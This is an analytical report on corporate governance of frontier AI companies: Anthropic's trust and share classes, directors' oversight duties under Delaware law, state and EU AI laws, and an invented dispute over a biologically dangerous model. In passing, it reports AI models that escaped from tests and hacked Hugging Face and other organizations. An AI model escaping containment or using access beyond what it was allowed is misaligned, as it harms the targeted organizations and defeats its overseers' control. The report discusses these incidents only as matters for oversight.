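For now, employees may get a vote on one of the trust's four directors. This director has "designated" status, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. When the trust names this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the decision to an employee vote.

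Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from the usual requirement of an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei, an insider, a seat on that committee, where she can help challenge the outsiders' choice of director.

The trust's directors have a majority of only one on the seven-seat board. If the employees rejected the trust's candidate and the seat stayed empty, the other six directors could split evenly.

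### Removing a director the trust supports

Imagine that Anthropic's managers want to get rid of a director who keeps objecting to new models, and that the trust wants the director to stay. Here is who would have to agree to a removal without cause:

| The director's seat | Who would have to agree |
| --- | --- |
| One of the trust's three ordinary seats | The trust |
| The trust's designated seat | The trust, and then either the nominating committee or the employees |
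| One of the three seats filled by the general vote | The founders, if a majority of them agree; otherwise a majority of the Class A votes cast |

The managers would therefore fail in the first two cases if the trustees stood firm. The employees' vote can stop the trust from removing a designated director, but it can't remove one against the trust's wishes. In the third case, the trust's support would make no difference.

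The managers might do better to wait until the designated director came up for reappointment. If the approval rule also applies to reappointments, the nominating committee could refuse its approval, and the employees would decide. The co-founders hold no Class E stock, but they manage the people who do. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, so a director who had delayed a popular model might lose such a vote.

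Delaware's protection for directors elected by a special class covers only removal without cause. Unless Anthropic's charter prevents it, the founders could probably use the general vote to remove a director for serious misconduct, but voting against a model wouldn't count as cause.

### Overruling or dissolving the trust

Anthropic's shareholders might try to change the trust itself instead of removing a director. Morley and his co-authors wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" to protect shareholders from the trustees. The required majority was to increase as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

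Some accounts put that majority at 85%, but the evidence for this is weak. The number appears in an earlier charter, which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes. Shareholders could satisfy the clause in either of two ways:

- The founders agreed, voting their common stock, along with holders of at least half of the Series A preferred stock, which went to early investors, and at least 75% of the other voting preferred stock.
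- Holders of at least 85% of all the voting stock agreed, leaving out the trust's own.

Even in the old charter, 85% was only one of two routes. The analysis also doubted that this clause was the failsafe Anthropic had described, and suggested that the real one might be in the separate trust agreement. When loops read the charter in October 2026, it contained no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's stock required both a large majority of several classes of stock and the trust's consent. If this was the same clause, even 85% of shareholders could not have used it without the trust's consent.

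The old wording no longer fits the company after its listing, because none of the five current classes is preferred stock. An 85% rule might still exist in the trust agreement, though the figure is unconfirmed for the listed company. Such a rule would now favor the founders. The Class A holders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they could never reach 85% alone. If the rule counted the founders' share, the founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9).

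The procedure for the designated director fits part of Mowshowitz's reading that founders and employees can overrule the trust, because it can involve a founder on the nominating committee and then the staff. But it covers only one seat, and a general power to overrule the trust would matter far more.

The filing also covers the possibility that Class T stock ceases to exist or ends up with someone who doesn't share Anthropic's mission. Anthropic wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but there might be no group of outsiders choosing directors.

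The trust therefore looks safe from the investors who bought shares in November. It is less safe from the founders and employees because they have more ways to get around it, even though they have less reason to want it abolished.

### Empty seats

The trust has often been short of members. Two of its first five, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left in December 2023 and April 2024, leaving three people with the power to choose Anthropic's outside directors. The trust didn't fill either seat until June 2025, when it appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

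Turnover continued in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust, but by late October he was no longer a trustee. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in the summer, and Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, in October. One seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The only one of the five original trustees still serving was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

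The vacancy on the company's board was more serious. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, probably because of a conflict of interest, and by late October the trust had not replaced him. It is hard to find someone who understands AI, has no conflicts and wants the job, but only the trust could fill the seat. While it was empty, the trust's appointees did not have a majority on the board, even as Anthropic prepared one of the largest share sales ever during those five months.

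The trustees don't say much in public. The *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) gives them about two pages at the end, after the company's assessment of its own progress. Trustees can also advise Anthropic privately, which may be most of what they do. Their advice can change a release if managers respect the person who gives it. But the company can ignore it, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it did.

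### Google's stake

After the listing, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owned 14.6%, before the underwriters' option to buy extra shares slightly diluted both stakes. Google's stake was worth about $200 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the sale. Google bought about $10 billion of that stake in a private sale alongside the listing, in which Microsoft also bought shares.

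All of Google's shares are Class N, so it can't vote on general matters. It profits if Anthropic's models do well, even though they compete with Gemini, but as a shareholder it can't stop Anthropic's directors from delaying a model. If Google sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares and gain votes, but the buyer would still have no say over the trust's four seats.

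Google has other ways to apply pressure. It supplies Anthropic with computing, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. If the board held back a major model for months, Anthropic could miss such a target. Microsoft similarly put pressure on OpenAI's board in 2023 without having a vote on it.

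Zinner points out that these contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company also expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, so it could risk displeasing one investor for a while. But its computing bills are very large, and it may need its suppliers' help again.

### The debate about the trust

Many of the trust's critics complain about its secrecy. The trust's terms were still undisclosed less than a month before the listing. In early October, loops had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. The voting agreement might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way, which would give the trustees less freedom than they seem to have.

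An earlier charter gives reason to worry about such documents. It required certain decisions on an unpublished list to have approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. On a seven-member board, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not have approved those decisions alone.

Morley and his co-authors presented the trust as a "modest experiment" that tries to combine profit with the public good. It is sensible to leave room for changes in an experiment, but that doesn't explain why the public can't read its terms. Publishing them would answer several of the critics' questions, with little obvious downside.

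Other critics doubt that the trustees know enough about AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees in October 2026 were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. Christiano, a former trustee, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

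When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it said it wanted trustees with expertise in a wide range of areas. Daniela Amodei added that he would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Trustees choose directors and don't approve models, so good judgment about people may matter more than the ability to interpret a safety test. This argument would be stronger if the directors they chose had expertise in AI safety, but none of the three in office was an AI safety researcher. The trust could largely fix this by appointing AI safety researchers to the two vacancies, one on the trust and one on the board.

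The founders' new share of control has revived the complaint that Anthropic's leaders hold the real power. In the filing, Anthropic defends it by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have also promised to give away most of their shares, which should weaken their financial incentive to rush. But founder control protects founders whether they are careful or not, as it does at Alphabet and Meta. A trust of outsiders is most useful if the founders' judgment goes wrong, and the founders now have a place in the arrangement for as long as enough of them stay.

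Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who criticized OpenAI's old structure, worries about the opposite problem, that outsiders may have too much power. His example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in response. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the independent board was "an ill-considered arrangement" and that its members could do what they liked, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

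Like that board, Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and lose nothing if the share price falls. But they can't make a decision like the one in 2021 themselves, because they act through directors, who have a legal duty to consider shareholders' interests. The failsafe Morley described was also meant for the kind of trustee Fried has in mind.

The outcome of the Ben & Jerry's case should also reassure investors more than people worried about AI. Because Unilever controlled the assets, it could sell the Israeli business to its local licensee in 2022, and sales in the territories continued despite the independent board's objections. At Anthropic, managers control the models, so the trust's directors would have to notice a similar move in time and have the votes to stop it.

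## Who can hold directors to their duties

If Alphabet's directors ignored evidence that a Gemini model was dangerous, the company's shareholders would be best placed to sue them. The shareholders would have to sue on the company's behalf and prove that the directors had acted in bad faith, and any money they won would go to Alphabet.

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, but they place nearly all the duties on companies rather than individual directors. The laws may still help shareholders who sue directors, because shareholders could cite a rule in them that the company broke or a warning they produced that the directors ignored.

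### From Caremark to Boeing

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged kickbacks to doctors. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He also thought a claim for breach of this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

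In 2006, Delaware's Supreme Court set out a test for holding directors liable for failing to keep watch over their company. Shareholders must show either that the directors set up no reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Carelessness isn't enough, because according to the law firm Goodwin (2019), shareholders must show that directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs".

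Most claims fail before anyone has to testify. The right to sue belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders have to convince a judge that at least half the directors couldn't make that decision impartially, and they need specific facts, usually from company records. Directors who met regularly and received some reports on the subject will probably win, even if the reports were poor.

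In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of Blue Bell Creameries got past this stage. Three people had died in 2015 after listeria contaminated the company's ice cream. Blue Bell's managers gave the board general updates on operations and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The company pointed out that it was subject to food safety regulation, but the Delaware Supreme Court answered that nominal compliance didn't show the board itself had a monitoring system (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

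The court called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell. According to the law firm Skadden (2019), directors have wide discretion over how they monitor such a risk, but they have to try to monitor it. If a board has no system for hearing about the danger most likely to ruin the company, a judge can infer that its directors weren't trying. Blue Bell nearly went under, and it had to lay off a third of its workers and accept new investment on bad terms, according to Barbera Corporate Law's *Delaware Affirms Key Oversight Function of Directors in Highly Regulated Industries*.

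A 2021 ruling about Boeing is closer to the situation at Alphabet. Shareholders sued after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's Audit Committee oversaw risk in general, but no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the shareholders alleged that the board had no regular schedule for discussing safety. The judge let the case go ahead, and insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it.

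### How the test would apply to Alphabet

Alphabet, like Boeing, has a general risk committee. None of Alphabet's committee charters mentions AI risk, just as none of Boeing's mentioned airplane safety. Alphabet's board told shareholders that the Risk and Compliance Committee helps with AI "as needed". If that means managers decide when directors hear about a model's safety tests, the arrangement is uncomfortably similar to Blue Bell's. The legal publisher JD Supra expects courts to demand more from boards whose products could affect public health or safety, and a model that could help someone build a biological weapon surely qualifies.

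But the charters are much weaker evidence than the minutes would be. Alphabet says its full board discusses AI regularly. If the minutes record a safety briefing every few months, a claim that the directors had no oversight system would almost certainly fail. Shareholders would then have to prove that the directors ignored a specific warning.

Alphabet could also argue that frontier models aren't as central to its business as ice cream was to Blue Bell's, because it still earns most of its money from advertising. Its statements to investors that AI is transforming everything it does would weaken that argument. OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't make the argument at all, because frontier models are their main business. But both of their boards have safety committees, so shareholders would have trouble claiming that they had no oversight system.

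A better defense is that courts have mostly applied the duty of oversight when companies broke the law, not when they took business risks. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. One reason was that the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors let the company break any law. Releasing a dangerous AI model may also be legal.

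California's law weakens this defense because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If Google skipped a test it had promised in its framework, it would break the law, and directors who knew and did nothing would be in a much worse position.

Even a strong claim wouldn't prevent a release, because it would come afterwards, and only if the company had lost money. If a model nearly caused a disaster, or harmed other people at little cost to Alphabet, shareholders would have almost nothing to recover.

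### The suit against Meta's directors

Shareholders sued Meta's directors in 2018 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They alleged that the board had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations, then agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion partly to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. Scott+Scott's *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta* lists Marc Andreessen among the defendants. Andreessen now sits on the Meta committee that weighs risk against growth.

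The trial began on July 16, 2025. It was the first on a Caremark claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The two sides settled after one day of testimony, so Zuckerberg did not have to testify and the judge did not rule on what the directors should have done.

Insurers will pay the $190 million settlement. The shareholders originally sought $7 billion or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), so the settlement is less than 3% of that amount. Meta must also strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*.

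Directors at other companies could reasonably conclude that they won't lose their own money, but they might still want to avoid seven years of litigation and having to explain themselves in court. The plaintiffs in the Meta case also had advantages that a suit over AI might lack, including an earlier government order that the company was accused of violating and a $5 billion payment that they could seek to recover.

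### Delaware's 2025 changes

In March 2025 Delaware changed its corporate law in favor of companies and their controlling shareholders, but left directors' duty of oversight unchanged. The changes make it easier for a company to protect its deals with insiders from lawsuits. When shareholders challenge such deals, courts must now strongly presume that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules.

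Shareholders now have a narrower right to inspect company records before they sue, which matters more for AI. They can generally get minutes and the papers that managers gave the board, but emails are much harder to obtain. Shareholders can still show from the minutes that a board never discussed safety, but they will find it harder to show that a director ignored a warning sent in a private message.

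### Enforcing a public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their shareholders can also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. Under Delaware law, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares are publicly traded, $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Going public made Anthropic's purpose much easier to enforce, because shareholders can now sue with $2 million of stock rather than a 2% stake. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported before its listing, $2 million buys little more than a millionth of the company. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it would have cost about $10 billion even at its 2025 valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns enough to sue, but it can replace the directors instead.

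Such a suit would be hard to win. The law protects an informed director without a conflict of interest unless no sensible person could have approved the decision, and directors normally owe no damages for getting the balance wrong. The public can't sue under this rule, even though the purpose is meant to benefit it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't either, at least not alone, because it holds only one share. So enforcement mostly depends on investors, many of whom would lose money if the directors became more cautious.

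State attorneys general can also enforce directors' duties at OpenAI because its parent is a charity. They can go to court if a charity's directors misuse its assets or abandon its purpose. This power gave California and Delaware leverage over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

Alphabet's directors may consider public safety, but nobody can sue them for neglecting a public purpose if they don't, because Alphabet is neither a public benefit corporation nor controlled by a charity.

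### What the new AI laws require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Whom it binds | The company | The company | The company, though the code also covers oversight by the board or a similar body |
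| Safety framework | Published, and must describe internal governance | The same | Sent to regulators, with a public summary where necessary |
| Named responsibility | None | Three contacts for the state | Responsibilities defined at each level of the company |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
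| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for some safety staff | None in the act | Yes, under general EU law |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and impose their fuller duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

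### California

SB 53 lets companies write their own safety frameworks and then requires them to follow what they wrote. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but it doesn't have to give directors any part in the decision. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing the law, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too quickly for detailed rules.

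One provision of California's SB 53 involves directors directly. Large developers must let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Alphabet's committee charters provide no such channel for AI safety, so state law now gives its directors information that the board never formally requested. This requirement may also make a later lawsuit easier, because a director who received a warning can hardly claim not to have known.

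Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents get these protections. Late amendments excluded contractors and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. For most kinds of incident, the law requires a report only if somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law a year earlier, asked California to also require monitoring during training and testing. That would help close the gap, but an executive at another AI company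 thinks the cost could hold back smaller competitors, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

In February 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of SB 53. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that this was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The California Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

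California acted more forcefully over Hugging Face. It subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued in mid-November, alleging that the company had knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). If California wins, the penalties could far exceed the penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

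States can also sue individuals under older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in 2026 under product liability and other laws and named Sam Altman personally, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The case concerns harm to users, including children, not whether the board did its job.

### New York

The RAISE Act originally required each developer to put particular senior staff in charge of compliance, according to DLA Piper (2025). The March 2026 amendments replaced its rules on frameworks with California's, which don't require this. A company must still give the state three points of contact, but they don't have to be directors or senior managers.

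New York's law could become stricter than California's because it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with broad power to write new rules. The department's cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers already require regular reports to the board. The department could try to require similar reports for frontier models, although the law's only examples of new rules are extra reporting and publication requirements.

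Federal officials may challenge the law before then. A Trump executive order directs agencies to oppose state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the New York and California laws "prime targets".

### The European Union

The EU's code of practice comes closest to prescribing how a company should organize its board. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. A company that signs agrees to define who oversees severe risks, who manages them and who checks the work. It can assign oversight to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.

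Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused. Google's safety framework doesn't identify the body in charge of oversight, but European regulators can ask the company which body it is. Alphabet could respond by adding frontier models to the charter of its Risk and Compliance Committee, or it could name an internal council, which would leave its directors no more involved than they are now. The code doesn't require a board committee or an internal council to approve a model's release.

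The Act's fines are large enough to concern directors. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so a fine of 3% of revenue would be more than $12 billion, thousands of times the maximum for one violation in California. The company would pay the fine, but shareholders could then sue the directors to recover the money, as they did at Meta.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 for information about models that had escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The Commission says it is still assessing the replies. The reported plans don't include Google, although Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May.

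Both companies have a possible defense, because the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the Act covers what happened during internal testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could fine a company for releasing a dangerous model but perhaps not for losing control of one before release.

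## One disputed release followed through all five companies

Lawsuits and fines usually come too late to settle a dispute inside a company about a launch that is days away, so managers and directors have to settle it themselves. The five companies would do this quite differently. The case below is invented, because the public has never been able to follow such a dispute from start to finish.

### The invented case

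A company plans to launch its best model in two weeks. New tests suggest it has crossed the company's most serious threshold for biological weapons. The safety staff want two more months to test it. The chief executive wants to launch on time with stricter filters and identity checks, and points out that a competitor already sells a model that seems about as dangerous.

Neither side is being unreasonable. The tests are hard to interpret, the safeguards might work, and a delay would be expensive.

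In the table, D means a company document, a contract or the law settles the point. P means testimony or a known episode shows what happens in practice, and U means the public record doesn't settle the point. All five chief executives sit on their own boards, so "outside director" means a director who isn't an executive. A majority of the full board could stop the release at every company, so the third row lists only people with a more direct power to do so. The entries for Anthropic and Meta follow the companies' April 2026 safety frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarizes.

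| Question | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to know? | The "appropriate governance function" (D), whose members are unknown (U) | The executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates (D) | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk (D) | The Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the SSC (D) | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, then the board and the LTBT (D) |
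| Must it reach an outside director before launch? | No rule found (D); actual practice (U) | No rule found (D); actual practice (U) | No rule found (D); actual practice (U) | Probably, because the SSC does a final review (P) | Only if a comparison with competitors plays a major role (D) |
| Who can stop the release? | The governance function (D) | The same officers (D) | The chief AI officer (D) | The SSC (D), which has delayed two models (P) | The chief executive (D); sometimes the LTBT (D) |
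| What must they weigh? | Safety and innovation (D) | The model's benefits and the remaining risk (D) | The remaining risk (D) | The nonprofit's mission (D) | Shareholders, people affected and the company's purpose (D) |
| Who could overrule or replace them? | Probably Sundar Pichai (U); above him the board, which the founders can replace (D) | Satya Nadella, then the board (D) | Mark Zuckerberg (D) | The nonprofit's board might replace members; whether it could lift a halt (U) | A majority of the board (D) |

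### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The chief executive would probably win the dispute at these three companies, because the safety staff would make their case to people who work for him.

Meta is now the clearest of the three about who decides. Under its April 2026 framework, the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, approves each release and supervises the director of alignment and risk. But Wang needs Zuckerberg's confidence to keep his job. Meta is also developing a channel for staff to report breaches of the framework, and Wang would be among those receiving the reports, including any about his own approvals.

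At Microsoft, the officers would at least receive a written recommendation, so a director who asked later could see what they had known. The lead independent director could put the dispute on the board's agenda if someone told her about it in time.

The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Alphabet can halt a release independently of executives. The competitor's model would also strengthen Pichai's case for release, because Google lets its reviewers take such models into account. The safety staff's best hope would be a risk manager willing to call the Risk and Compliance Committee directly. The committee's three members could then ask for an emergency board meeting, where the seven independent directors could outvote Pichai and the founders.

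Two weeks is long enough for that, but it may be too short for Larry Page and Sergey Brin to replace the directors, so a first delay would probably hold. In the next dispute, the directors would still know that the founders could replace them.

Safety staff at any of the five companies could also file a report through the anonymous channel that California's law requires. But companies have to pass these reports to directors only once a quarter, so the directors might not see this one until after the launch.

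### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would presumably recommend a delay, and Sam Altman could reject its advice. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to take away that power. That power matters less here than it would elsewhere, because under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework the SSC "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action".

If the committee decides by majority, three of its five members would have to support a halt. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano seem the most likely to insist on more tests. The third vote would have to come from Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman or Paul Nakasone, who also sit on the company's board. The outcome could therefore depend on one person who will have heard Altman's argument in another meeting.

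Reviewers for the institute complained that OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. But the SSC can order a halt even if a model meets those requirements, so the competitor's model wouldn't decide the outcome.

Altman might then turn to the nonprofit's board. OpenAI would have to notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, though it's less clear that replacing a member would count.

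### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the process depends largely on how the chief executive, Dario Amodei, justifies the release. If he argues only that the safeguards are good enough, he makes the final decision under the Responsible Scaling Policy. He and the responsible scaling officer must then share that decision "promptly" with the board and the trust. The directors elected by the trust could still try to stop the launch, but they would have to call a vote and win it within days.

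The rules are much stricter if the comparison with competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the risk report, which analyzes the dangers of Anthropic's models. The trustees' stock gives them no veto over models, but here they could block the decision by withholding approval. At Google, the competitor's model would instead make a release easier to approve.

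Amodei may well want to use that argument. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

The trust's vote has several weaknesses:

- Someone has to judge whether the comparison played a major role. If that is Amodei, he could avoid the vote by relying on the safeguards alone.
- Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. A launch in two weeks might fall between them.
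- The policy doesn't cover cyberattacks or manipulation, which Anthropic handles under a separate framework. If the tests had found a dangerous hacking ability, this rule wouldn't have given the trust a vote.
- The vote comes from a company policy, so the trust could probably lose it much more easily than its right to elect directors.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also criticized version 3.0 of the policy for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally. The trust's vote partly makes up for this, because someone other than the chief executive has to accept the argument that competitors are just as dangerous.

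### The government's part

American officials might stop the launch before any director did. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as in effect requiring approval before release. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would put that requirement into law, and two other bills would also let the government block dangerous models.

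This makes the boards' powers less important for the most dangerous launches, as long as officials get the same test results as the safety staff. But officials may care about different things. They might worry less about a model that deceives its users than about one that can break into computers, and a company's directors would still have to deal with the deceptive model.

### The same model used only inside the company

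Now suppose the chief executive cancels the launch but wants every engineer to use the model for coding and experiments. The safety staff object again, but fewer rules support their objection.

Google's safety framework (D) would not require anyone to approve this use, because the model's only known danger is that it could help with biological weapons.

The SSC's explicit power to halt a release wouldn't apply at OpenAI, and its wider approval right depends on an unpublished contract (U). OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished testing its best public model only after many of its own teams were using it (P). The company also acknowledged that internal use becomes a risk in itself once a model is very good at hacking, and described a system that monitors its coding agents. That system helps managers notice trouble but doesn't give directors a say in whether internal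 use starts.

Anthropic's risk reports must include a review of decisions to use the most capable models internally (D), so the board and the trust would eventually find out, but engineers might have used the model for months by then. Meta's director of alignment and risk is responsible for reports on internal use (D), but it is unclear whether outside directors see them (U). At Microsoft, executives would again decide whether the risk was serious enough to pause development (D).

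The EU's code covers decisions about a model's development, release and use, but neither it nor California's law requires a director to approve them.

### What the outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies but leaves out Microsoft. Seven experts graded the companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, though not every expert graded every subject.

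| | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B | B- | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 4.7 |

The governance grade covers little about boards, though the order looks plausible. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns company structure. On structure, the evidence sheet for reviewers described Google DeepMind only as a for-profit company that is part of Google, and Meta only as a for-profit company. It did not mention their board committees or the founders' votes.

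The index gave OpenAI and Google full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while Anthropic and Meta got zero. In the invented case, the staff are opposing the chief executive, so that channel could matter more than most of the index's other measures. Google's score is based partly on its own survey answers, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

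The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, and each reviewer could weigh the indicators differently. The institute also finished gathering evidence before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident and before Anthropic filed to list its shares.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates the companies' safety frameworks. Its ratings aren't fully independent confirmation, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the second column of the table.

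*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its agreements with California and Delaware, looks more directly at the board. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", mainly because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also serve on the company's board. This is a fair criticism of nonprofit control in general, but it doesn't show whether the SSC would stop a particular model.

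Fan and Nguyen compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and asked whether such companies neglect ordinary good governance while trying to build a public mission into their structure. They called the structures "conflict-laden". But they published in spring 2025, before OpenAI's restructuring, and their case studies didn't include Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta. They propose a safety committee, but the invented case suggests that it would change the outcome at those three companies only if it could order a halt itself.

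### Who would understand the test results

Even directors with the power to stop a model have to decide whether the safety staff are right. This is how much expertise the most relevant committees have:

| Company | Committee | AI researchers among its members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Risk and Compliance, three members | None, though Marty Chávez has a degree in computer science |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy, five members in October 2025 | Apparently none, and Reid Hoffman is leaving |
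| Meta | Audit & Privacy, three members | Apparently none |
| OpenAI | SSC, five members | Two, Kolter and Christiano |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk, two members | None |

At least six of Alphabet's ten directors have a scientific or technical background, but three of them are Pichai, Page and Brin. Dario Amodei probably knows more about AI than anyone else on Anthropic's board. In the hypothetical case, he and Pichai would be the ones asking for the release, so their fellow directors would need someone else to check the argument for it.

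Meta's charter requires members of the Audit & Privacy Committee to understand privacy and compliance, but not AI. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in its trustees, yet none of its four trustees in October 2026 was an AI safety researcher. That would matter a good deal if the trustees had to vote on a risk report.

Directors can hire experts, as Alphabet's risk committee may do without asking management. But finding an expert, agreeing on confidentiality and getting access to the model could easily take the full two weeks. Having someone already in place would be much faster. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If those auditors can speak to directors without managers present, a board with no AI researchers would at least have someone to consult.
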